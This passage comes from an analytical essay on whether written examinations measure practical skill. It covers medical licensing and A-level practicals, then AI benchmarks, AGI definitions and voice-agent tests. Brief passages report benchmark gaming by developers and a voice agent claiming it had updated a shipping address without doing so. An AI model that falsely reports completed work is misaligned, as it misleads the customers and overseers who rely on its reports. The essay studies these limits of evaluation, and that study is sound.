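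Self-selection is the main rival explanation for the high pass rate. In *The Changing Pool of International Medical Graduates*, Whelan and colleagues (2002) found that the number of foreign graduates taking the first written licensing paper fell by 54.5 percent between 1995 and 2001, from 36,983 to 16,828. Registrations for the second paper fell by 61.8 percent, from 31,751 to 12,122. Whelan and colleagues thought the quality of applicants had improved.

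A fall this large could explain the whole improvement. Suppose 32 of every 100 doctors who would once have applied would have failed, as in the pilot. If 54 now stay away, including all 32 of those, everyone left will pass without having learned anything new. Real applicants can't judge their chances so precisely, and some good doctors presumably stayed away because of the cost of the trip. KFF Health News, in *Fewer Foreign Medical Students Choose To Study in the United States*, quotes the researchers as saying only that it was "possible" that the new test had contributed to the fall.

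Self-selection explains the change in the reasons for failure less well. Doctors can probably tell that their English is poor more easily than that their examination technique is poor, so those with poor English should be at least as likely to stay away as those with poor technique. If communication still became the usual reason for failure, many candidates may have worked on their examination technique, which a short course can improve faster than their English. The scoring rules could also have produced some of this pattern.

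There is some direct evidence that people prepared for the test. The Commission heard what it called anecdotal evidence that several foreign medical schools were changing their courses or sending students to preparation classes, and that students were choosing to spend more time with patients. HealthDay's *New U.S. Docs Score Low on Bedside Manner* (2001) describes a small study in which new hospital doctors examined a young adult's abdomen while a senior doctor watched. The 35 who had trained abroad did better throughout than the 113 who had trained in America, although the American-trained doctors had all finished in the top quarter of their class. Only those trained abroad had been required to pass the practical test, and most of them said they had taken courses for it.

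That is the reverse of the 1985 result for physical examination. One expert quoted by HealthDay blamed American doctors' reliance on technology, but this alone wouldn't explain why foreign graduates had been the weaker group in the pilot. Another pointed out that the foreign doctors might simply have become good at taking such tests. They had also passed a much stricter selection than the doctors in the pilot. Any benefit in the hospitals seems to have been small. Tsichlis and colleagues examined a survey of training programme directors and found that the share of foreign graduates they considered deficient had fallen by only 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the skill.

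American medical schools also seem to have changed their teaching when a similar examination became compulsory for their students in 2004. Tsichlis and colleagues criticise that examination on several grounds but still credit it with improving the teaching of clinical skills. *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative* similarly claims that the national examinations "undoubtedly drove" support for teaching these skills. Its members teach them, so they were well placed to see this but also had reason to want it to be true. Changing a course also does not guarantee that students become more skilled.

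If the test had improved preparation, one might expect skills to decline after it was abolished. A study presented in April 2026, *Validating ECFMG Certification Policy Changes Using ACGME Milestones*, checked this among 13,621 foreign graduates who started training in internal medicine between 2021 and 2023. Some had taken the old practical examination, and others had qualified through the routes that replaced it. After six months, their programmes' ratings of patient care and communication did not differ significantly between the two groups. Doctors who had once failed the old examination did get slightly lower ratings, so it had measured something relevant.

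But it was too early for the mechanism to have had much effect. Most of these doctors had spent years in medical school expecting to take the old examination, and those who did not take it still had to demonstrate clinical skills another way. The study also compared each doctor with the average for their programme. If a whole year's intake had become worse at examining patients, each doctor's position relative to that average could have stayed the same.

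### Science practicals in English schools

In England, students who want to study science at university usually take A levels at about 18, and universities choose among them largely by their grades. Schools began teaching reformed science A levels in September 2015. Teachers now had to watch each student do at least 12 practical exercises over the course and judge the work against five criteria, such as using equipment safely. Students receive a pass or "not classified", which appears beside their grade. According to Tes, a magazine for teachers, this result doesn't count toward the grade or the points that universities use in admissions. At least 15 percent of the marks in the written papers are for questions about practical work, such as how to design an experiment or interpret its data.

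The Gatsby Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, two charities that fund science education, feared that schools would neglect practical work once it no longer counted toward the grade. The mechanism seems to imply the same. Ofqual, the exam regulator, checked whether this had happened by testing new undergraduates before their university teaching began.

In *The impact of qualification reform on the practical skills of A level science students*, Cadwallader compared students who took the old A levels in 2016 with those who took the new ones in 2017 and 2018. Fifteen university departments took part at first, and 13 in the last year. Students spent 15 minutes at each of five or six stations while an assessor marked them against a checklist. For example, biology students had to find a white blood cell under a microscope, chemistry students set up a burette, and physics students used an oscilloscope.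 The table gives the average percentage of the checklist that students achieved. The last column adjusts for their A-level results and university, with a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the published standard errors.

| Subject | Number of students (2016, 2017, 2018) | 2016, old course | 2017, new course | 2018, new course | Adjusted change, 2016 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
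| Biology | 138, 298, 278 | 36.6 | 43.6 | 47.5 | +6.8 (3.9 to 9.7) |
| Chemistry | 109, 185, 202 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 66.2 | -0.8 (-3.7 to 2.1) |
| Physics | 293, 225, 131 | 60.0 | 61.2 | 60.0 | -1.5 (-4.5 to 1.6) |

The predicted collapse didn't happen. Biology students improved, and there was no clear change in chemistry or physics, though the intervals include small declines in both. Two universities dropped out of the physics sample before 2018. When Cadwallader excluded them from every year's data, physics students on the new course scored about 3 points lower than those on the old one. That difference was only just statistically significant for 2018 and not quite significant for 2017.

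Students' A-level grades, which came mostly from written papers, only weakly predicted how they would do at the stations. After controlling for university, each extra grade in biology was associated with only about 2 more percentage points on the checklist, and the chemistry grade had no significant effect. However, universities admit students by grade, which narrows the range of grades and makes any relationship harder to detect. Differences between universities were much larger. Biology students at one university scored 19 points higher than those at another after adjustment, although their average A-level grade was much lower. It is unclear from the data whether they were better in the laboratory or had more generous assessors.

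The results are also limited to students who went on to study science and agreed to take part, and these students may be the least likely to lose interest in practical work. A school that had given up experiments might have few students in the sample. The course content changed along with the tests, so the improvement in biology may have little to do with how students were examined. The assessors also knew which year's students they were watching, since each year's students had all taken the same version of the course.

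This result is weaker evidence against the mechanism than it first appears. The old practical assessment counted toward the grade, but it concentrated on planning experiments and analysing data, and scored hands-on skill little or not at all. The reform therefore removed a mark that had given students little reason to practise with equipment, and required teachers to watch them use it. Examination boards check that schools comply. Students on the new biology and physics courses reported more frequent practical work than their predecessors, though Cadwallader cites a Durham University survey of over 4,000 teachers and technicians which found that total hours had hardly changed.

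Cadwallader suggests that biology improved because the old assessment had narrowed the teaching. Only a few biology experiments suited it, and teachers may have drilled students in those and neglected others. Work with microbes was apparently rare because it was hard to manage and gave unreliable results. If so, biology is still a case of a test narrowing what was taught, but the old test was responsible. This explanation is a guess made after seeing the results, and Cadwallader offers several others. One is that the reform helped weaker students most and the biology sample had more of them.

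Gatsby and Wellcome continued to argue that hands-on skill should count toward the final grade. Ofqual's study can't show whether they were right, because neither the old A level nor the new one included a graded test in which an examiner watched students work.

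## Surveys of what AI benchmarks contain

AI researchers took many of their early questions for language models from written examinations, but left out the practical tests that often went with them. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the American medical licensing examination. MedQA, released the same year, took about 61,000 questions from medical licensing examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. It has only multiple-choice questions, although until March 2020 American candidates also had to question and examine actors playing patients.

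When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on dozens of exams written for people. It reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test-takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later objected that this percentile was based on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 48th percentile among people who passed.

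By the end of 2024, the best models scored above 90 percent on both MMLU and MedQA, which left little room to tell newer models apart. Researchers responded with harder questions. When Humanity's Last Exam came out in 2025, the best model scored 13.4 percent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and a later one reached 44.7 percent. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, now lists a top score of 60.6 percent on a version called Diamond. Specialists wrote these questions for AI models rather than students, but models still answer them in a few words or by choosing an option.

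Developers now advertise other kinds of test. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, leads with results in research mathematics, puzzles and agent tasks, none of them from a human examination. In an agent task, a model works through many steps using software such as a web browser or a code editor.

### Why text persists

Text answers are cheap to collect, a computer can score them, and anyone can repeat the test on new models. Judging finished work can be very expensive. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, such as animations, product designs and floor plans. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept them. Scale Labs acknowledges that this process makes it hard to test new models often.

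The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives some of the running costs. Each project is limited to 24 hours and usually $50 of model use, or $150 for Fable 5, an expensive model from Anthropic. If every project reached its spending limit, one run would cost $12,000, or $36,000 for Fable 5, excluding evaluators' pay.

Text benchmarks can also be much longer, which reduces chance error, as it did when American medical examiners moved from essays to multiple choice. If a model gets a share p of n independent questions right, the 95 percent confidence interval is about

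p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95 percent margin of sampling error is half a percentage point either way for a score of 90 percent on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, and about 5 points for a score of 21 percent on 240 freelance projects.

Having an AI model do the judging would save money. The Center for AI Safety tried this with an agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted the agent until it matched human verdicts on older models, then gave it the work of two newer ones. Human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.33 percent of Opus 4.8's, while the automated judge accepted 17.9 percent and 18.8 percent. The judge ranked models in nearly the right order but greatly overstated how good the new ones were.

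In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. To notice the mismatch, an evaluator has to open the 3D model in design software and look around. Judging such work is difficult partly because it takes some of the same skill as doing it, and an AI judge may lack that skill too.

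The ease of scoring text also affects what models learn. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for successful attempts, so they need a quick way to recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Benchmarks with checkable answers are therefore likely to cover the skills that are improving fastest.

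Developers also have a commercial interest in improving whatever a leaderboard ranks, and schools under pressure to raise scores behave similarly. Kearns cites a study that found selective reporting by large companies had distorted Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer can read published descriptions of test tasks and then buy or generate training data for similar ones. A company that just wants a model to be good at cybersecurity would collect much the same data, so this needn't involve cheating. Bean and colleagues add that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, they end up choosing methods that suit it, even if they all act in good faith.

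### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest check of whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model cut them to 522 by removing papers that clearly didn't qualify. From these, 29 experts chose 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark and answered 21 questions about each. Two experts read a sample of 46 papers separately and agreed only moderately (an average kappa of .52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the percentages are approximate.

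| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scored at least partly by exact match with a key | 81.3% |
| Scored only by exact match | 40.7% |
| Used multiple-choice questions at least partly | 40.0% |
| Used human examinations or other existing sources | 38.2% |
| Scored at least partly by human raters | 13.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
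| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Many benchmark makers also took whatever questions were easy to get, which Bean and colleagues call convenience sampling. They report that 12.3 percent of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0 percent in part, although their recommendations mention only the 27 percent. Questions chosen for people may be unrepresentative in ways that matter for a model. Students take the AIME, an American mathematics competition, without calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles harder arithmetic.

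The eight recommendations resemble Messick's work on validity. Researchers should define the ability they want to measure, keep other abilities out of the score, choose a representative sample of tasks, and explain the limits of any questions they reuse. They should also check whether models have already seen the questions, use statistics to compare models, study the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Bean and colleagues suggest separating reading comprehension from reasoning, since its creators say the problems require both. They still judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but a problem arises when people read the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

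The review excluded any benchmark that needed audio or video, so it can't show how rarely benchmarks test speech or physical work. It also missed benchmarks that companies published outside the six conferences. Its figures describe academic tests that use text and still images, and few of these include a complete piece of real work.

### Office tasks that a text examination can test

Another approach is to start from jobs and ask how much of each a text benchmark could cover. In *Self-building benchmarks* (November 2025), del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler did this with O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. They took 2,058 core tasks from three groups of office jobs: business and finance, management, and computing and mathematics. They asked an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tools and materials a practical exam of each task would need and whether a candidate could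 take the exam remotely.

Only 149 tasks, or 7.2 percent, passed the filter for an exam that uses only text and data, without tools. The share was 9.8 percent in business and finance, 6.9 percent in management and 3.9 percent in computing and mathematics. Computing came last, even though code is text, because programmers need to run it.

Most of the excluded 93 percent of office tasks needed software, such as a spreadsheet or a web browser, rather than physical work, and today's agents can use both kinds of software. An AI model sorted the tasks, apparently without a systematic check by people who do these jobs. The 7 percent is best read as a rough, though strikingly low, estimate of how much office work fits the format of a written test.

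AI models then wrote, took and marked examinations for the 149 tasks. The best median score was 79 percent. GPT-4o, an older model, failed to submit a valid answer almost half the time, often because it wrote instructions for doing the work instead of doing it. When asked to analyse a farm's accounts, it offered "a step-by-step guide". An examination that asked only for an explanation of the work would not have revealed this failure.

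Models from 2024 averaged 40.5 percent and those from 2025 averaged 66.5, but some of this improvement came from following the required format more often. Three of the four 2024 models failed to submit a valid answer at least a third of the time and received a zero each time. Scores also vary widely between tasks that seem similar. Models averaged 100 percent on scheduling classes but 23.7 on preparing work schedules for casino staff. Each score is based on only a few machine-written tests, so the gap may come from the tests rather than the tasks.

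### Agent benchmarks and the labour market

Agent benchmarks allow tools that written tests leave out. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 such benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET. They used an AI model to match a sample of tasks to job types and skills, and its matches agreed with those of human annotators about 90 percent of the time.

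Computing and mathematics had by far the most benchmark tasks, though these jobs account for only 7.6 percent of American employment. Other kinds of computer work were scarce, so agents' inability to do physical work doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88 percent of management work, 71 percent of architecture and engineering work, and 70 percent of legal work is digital, but these fields supplied only 1.4, 0.7 and 0.3 percent of the benchmark examples, respectively. They attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", meaning that researchers prefer tasks they can state briefly and check easily.

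Only two of the 43 benchmarks are in the physical category, and one of those, BEHAVIOR-1K, takes place in a simulator. The benchmarks concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Wang and colleagues put the total at under 5 percent, but their figures add up to 5.5. The benchmarks rarely test dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

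The benchmarks together touch 85.4 percent of the skills in the list, but this result is less reassuring than it looks. A single example is enough for a skill to count, and many O*NET skills don't distinguish digital from physical work. A mechanic listening to an engine and an agent reading a web page are both "getting information", so a task that involves only reading a web page can count as covering both.

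A reader who sees only the score for an occupation can easily take it for a grade on the whole profession, even when the questions cover only part of the work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines (2026)* gives a score of 0.88 for economists, based on 114 questions, but those questions cover only two of the ten work activities it lists as relevant to the job.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a benchmark from occupational lists, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields such as chip design, finance and software. Their benchmark deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance, and the best model scores 12 percent. This design makes sense for an investor who wants to know where AI will earn money soonest, but it can't show what share of human work a model can do, because that share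 depends partly on the omitted occupations.

### Benchmarks made from real work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) covers 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the occupations are all mainly digital. The model produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and an expert compares it with a human professional's version without knowing which is which.

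*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval with the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a set of tasks for bankers, consultants and lawyers. The table draws mainly on this comparison, with newer Remote Labor Index scores from Scale Labs.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Source | Written by experts | Written by experts | Real freelance projects |
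| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Office documents | Short text answers | Images, video, 3D models |
| Irrelevant files to sort through | No | Yes | No |
| Talking to the client | No | No | No |
| Physical work | No | No | No |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |
| Latest score found | No newer comparable result | No newer result | 21.25% |

The GDPval score counts both wins and ties against the human professional. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* rates newer models against each other on GDPval tasks, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1,866. These ratings don't show how often any of the models matches a person.

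The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 percent when the benchmark came out. Less than a year later, Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent. Opus 5.5 now leads with 21.25 percent, one project out of 240 ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent. Evaluators still reject nearly four-fifths of the best model's work.

The same model can score very differently on two tests of paid digital work. At its highest setting, GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71 percent of GDPval tasks, but at a medium setting it completed only 2.5 percent of the freelance projects to a client's standard. The settings explain some of the gap, and Brand and Burnham suspect that the early freelance tests gave models too little time and poor software. Most of it probably comes from the work itself, since GDPval consists mainly of research and writing, while the freelance projects are mainly multimedia work.

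METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a length of time instead of a percentage. It times skilled people on each task and then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half. METR's original results showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these results with far longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

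However, the tasks are mostly software, and the curve assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for a model. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in freelance projects, where success stayed flat or rose slightly with human time. Current models finish some digital art in minutes but can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. So a ten-hour horizon wouldn't mean that a model can do half of all jobs that take a person ten hours.

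### Definitions of general intelligence

Some of the best-known definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) deliberately leave out physical skill. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind ranked AI systems by how many non-physical tasks they can do and how well they do them compared with skilled adults. They noted that AI's physical abilities lagged behind its other abilities. They thought physical ability makes a system more general but shouldn't be required for AGI, though they allowed that a system might need a body as a means of learning some things about the world.

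*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, memory, vision and hearing, from a theory that psychologists built on human test scores, and gives them equal weight. Some versions of that theory also include touch and skilled movement, but Hendrycks and colleagues leave these out because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and motors.

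This is close to Turing's reason for using typed messages, and it's a fair choice for anyone whose question is about thinking. But it assumes that physical skill divides neatly into a mind and some equipment. A trainee who strips the thread of a spark plug usually has good hands but hasn't learned how much force to use and when to stop. A definition that leaves out movement also excludes this kind of learning.

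Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and reports OpenAI's view that GPT-6 Astra probably marks the beginning of AGI. The definition doesn't exclude physical work, so whether the model meets it depends partly on how much valuable work is physical. Even a perfect GDPval score can't settle the question, because the benchmark contains only occupations that are mainly digital.

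### Why an examination's validity for people does not carry over

Test makers establish what an examination measures by trying it out on people. Many use item response theory, which in a common version gives the chance that someone answers a question correctly as

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing the answer, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. Test makers estimate a, b and c from people's answers and throw out questions with a low a. Roschelle, in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, points out that this process guarantees nothing about other kinds of test-taker. A question may be hard for trainees because the answer is on a page of the manual that few of them read, so a correct answer is a sign of an unusually thorough mechanic. A model may have trained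 on that page, so the same answer from a model is not a sign of thoroughness.

Roschelle also compares language models to a house painter he met on a flight, who had learned a great deal of physics from encyclopedias but couldn't trace it back to first principles. The comparison is much less convincing now, at least in mathematics, where models have since helped to solve long-standing open problems. But his point about calibration doesn't depend on it, because researchers would still need separate evidence that a test made for people measures the same thing in a model, however brilliant it is.

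The difficulty is greater when a written score is used to estimate a practical one. In people, the two agree partly because the same training produces both. Suppose each week of a mechanics' course adds two points to a trainee's written score and two to the practical score, because trainees spend mornings in class and afternoons in the workshop. Among trainees who have completed between 5 and 30 weeks, the correlation between the scores will be 1. Suppose someone else reads the course books for 30 weeks and never enters the workshop. This person scores 60 on the written test, the same as the best trainees, and zero on the practical test. The correlation among the trainees could not have revealed this possibility, because they had all learned both things together.

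The correlations come from American troops who had all handled the equipment. A language model is more like the reader than the trainees, so those correlations don't apply to it.

Shared training isn't the only reason people's written and practical scores agree. Some people learn most things faster than others, and general aptitude tests predicted how well troops would do in practical tests. But the high-aptitude troops became skilled by training with equipment, so their results show that able people learn practical work well, not that they can do it without practice. Even if high examination scores show that a model has great general ability, the troops' results don't show that it would be good at practical work it hasn't practised.

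General ability in models may also differ from general ability in people. Kearns explains that when researchers analyze benchmark results with the methods psychologists use on human test scores, the main factor they extract largely reflects the model's size, which has no counterpart in people. Kearns's method separates size from ability and predicts results on unseen tasks better, but those tasks are also text, so the improvement offers no evidence about physical work.

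This argument removes only one reason for believing that a model has a practical skill, and it doesn't show that models lack such skills. A low exam score would be equally poor evidence that a robot controller can't tighten a bolt.

### When the work is text

The best reply is that much work, such as drafting contracts or proving theorems, is itself text, so no skill needs to carry over from the written test to practice. Many American bar exams already include a section where candidates draft a document from a file of facts and law, which makes it a practical test in Ryle's sense. The argument about spark plugs doesn't apply to a score on that section, provided the marking is good.

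Benchmarks can test more kinds of work as agents learn to use software. According to figures from Wang and colleagues, most management, legal and engineering work is digital, so a benchmark could in principle have a model do it and score the result. Brand and Burnham expect models to become more useful in practice as they improve on such benchmarks. They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programmers, who now spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

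A benchmark built from real text work can still miss much of the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. A colleague might reject code that passes every automatic test. METR has since added tasks that need judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful.

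In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of combined benchmark scores. The test reflects one employer's standards, but research and writing should suit a language model about as well as any work does. If high benchmark scores overstate competence even there, the models' inability to do physical tasks can't be the cause.

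One likely cause is that the benchmarks state each task completely. GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all give the model one set of instructions and then grade what it hands in. A freelance designer would ask what the client meant by "modern", show a draft and revise it based on the client's reaction. Scale Labs now runs HiL-Bench, which scores whether agents notice missing information and ask about it, and the best model gets 79.67 percent. HiL-Bench starts to test conversation, but asking a good question is only the first step in an exchange where each answer affects what comes next.

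## Tests of AI models in speech and live questioning

An oral examination puts a candidate through that kind of exchange aloud. AI researchers can test speech and follow-up questions separately. They can play a model a recorded question, which adds only speech, or have an examiner question it at length in a typed chat, which adds only follow-up. A model might do badly in an oral examination because it misheard a name or because it couldn't defend its answer, and a single score would not show which.

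### How voice systems work

ChatGPT's first voice feature chained three models together, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026). One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. The chain was slow, and a transcript loses tone and pacing. OpenAI then built a single model that took in and produced sound directly, but it still had to wait for the user to finish. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that a small program had to guess when the user had finished. Guessing too early cut the user off, and guessing too late made the reply feel sluggish. Newer systems are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time.

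Delay matters because many language models answer hard questions better if they first write out lengthy reasoning that the user doesn't see. Someone typing may wait half a minute, but on the phone that much silence sounds like a dropped call. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares text to drafting and speech to a live performance. A text model can find a mistake and start again before the user reads anything, while a voice model that starts talking within a second is committed to its first approach.

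OpenAI's GPT-Live addresses this by keeping the conversation going while a text model works on the hard question in the background, and then reporting the result.

### Competition mathematics read aloud

Lin and colleagues built a benchmark called VERA from 2,931 questions in five text benchmarks. They dropped questions that needed a diagram, had AI models rewrite the rest for listening ("≥" became "greater than or equal to"), and had a synthetic voice read them out. An AI judge marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 97.8 percent of a sample of 1,000. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems.

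| Questions | GPT-5, text | GPT-4o, text | GPT-realtime, speech | GPT-5 in a voice chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 74.8 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 59.1 |
| Web research | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 13.0 |
| Graduate science | 42.2 | 21.7 | 13.0 | 31.7 |
| Long documents | 80.8 | 12.2 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Facts | 48.3 | 37.5 | 27.4 | 31.0 |
| Average | 51.7 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 27.0 |

Most of the 40.4-point average gap between GPT-5 and GPT-realtime probably has little to do with sound. GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers, while GPT-realtime was built to reply quickly. In mathematics, the difference was almost 69 points. GPT-4o, an older text model that also answers without long reasoning, got only 10.4 percent in mathematics and beat GPT-realtime by 5.2 points on average. Lin and colleagues say that they compared different commercial systems and can't isolate the effect of speech. They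 deliberately chose the strongest text models, which makes sense for someone deciding whether to type a question or ask it aloud.

The voice chain in the last column had GPT-5 do the reasoning and a faster model turn it into speech. It kept most of GPT-5's score in mathematics but took 10.5 seconds on average to start talking. It failed almost completely on long documents because those questions require an exact quotation, and the faster model paraphrased.

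Lin and colleagues did not test people on the spoken questions. The mathematics problems take an average of 44 seconds to read aloud, and a student who can solve one on paper might well fail if they had to keep it all in their head, because the spoken version would also test memory.

### The same model, reading and listening

Giving one model the same question as text and as sound is more informative. *IHBench* (2026), which tests how well voice agents resume a task after an interruption, includes this comparison. For six configurations of Google's Gemini, the text and sound scores were within two points of each other. Nine configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored about 8 points lower with sound on one of the main measures.

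The loss also depends on the type of question. *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces most of the gap in two small open models to one kind of puzzle, "web of lies", in which people accuse each other of lying and the model has to work out whether the last person is truthful. The models solved up to 91.6 percent of these puzzles in text but did no better than guessing when they heard them. Without these puzzles, one model was slightly better in speech, and the other's gap fell from 13.1 points to 3.9. Instructing the models to list the people first recovered 16 points for one and 24 for the other, which suggests they were losing track of who was who. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) found a broader problem with reasoning in a similar small model, whose average gap grew from 3.1 percent on ordinary questions to 19.7 percent on harder ones.

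Speech can also be the better format. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) describes a set of questions in which the sound carries clues to the answer. One model scored 34.3 points higher on them with audio than with text alone, partly because of how it formatted its answers. A transcript leaves out tone of voice, so a written test can't measure whether a model hears sarcasm. Most spoken questions don't depend on sound in this way. In *AHELM* (2025), a simple system that transcribed the audio and passed the transcript to a text model ranked sixth out of 17 on a wide range of audio tasks, though it did poorly on tasks such as identifying music.

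### Phone calls with a job to finish

The most useful comparison for practical work comes from customer service. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns 278 tasks from an existing typed test into phone calls. A language model writes the caller's lines and a synthetic voice speaks them. The caller might want to change a flight, return an order or sort out a phone plan. The agent has to follow company policy and use the company's software, and whether it passes depends mostly on whether the database ends up in the right state.

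In text, GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the tasks. Voice systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed between 31 and 51 percent on a clear line with American callers. When the researchers added background noise, varied accents and interruptions, their scores fell to between 26 and 38 percent. As with VERA, much of the difference between text and voice came from reasoning. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, completed 54 percent, only three points more than the best voice system on a clear line.

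Ray and colleagues had two people review 91 failed calls. The most common obstacle was the identity check at the start, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when the caller spelled them out. Other failures had nothing to do with hearing. For example, one agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without using any tool to do it.

Accents lowered the score of xAI's system by 18 points on the retail tasks but Google's by only 1. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are rough. An agent that answers the phone has to understand callers' accents, which the typed test doesn't measure.

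The gap narrowed quickly in 2026. Sierra, the company that developed the test, reports in *τ-voice* that the best voice score rose from 30 percent, for a model released in August 2025, to 67 percent in April 2026. The biggest jump came when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it speaks. The table compares the main text and speech scores and adds a test in Persian from *PARSA-Bench* (2026).

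| Test | Text | Speech | Same model in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARSA-Bench, reading comprehension (Wikipedia) | 97.8% | 92.2% | Yes |
| PARSA-Bench, multiple choice | 59.4% | 40.2% | Yes |
| VERA, average | 51.7% | 11.3% | No |
| τ-Voice, best voice system in the original study, realistic line | 85% | 38% | No |
| τ-Voice, best voice system in April 2026 | About 85% | 67% | No |

The 67 percent figure may be too high. BestHub's *First End-to-End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis measured the same xAI model at 52.1 percent on the same 278 tasks. Differences in how testers set up the calls can evidently change the score by about 15 points.

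By early December 2026, the top score for customer service calls on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* was 82.8 percent. According to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis now uses a second version of the test, and scores on the two versions aren't comparable, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 85 percent for text. Text models have also improved. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists a developer-reported score of 99.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on the typed telecom tasks. Voice systems have clearly gained on the text models of early 2026, but how far they trail today's text models is uncertain.

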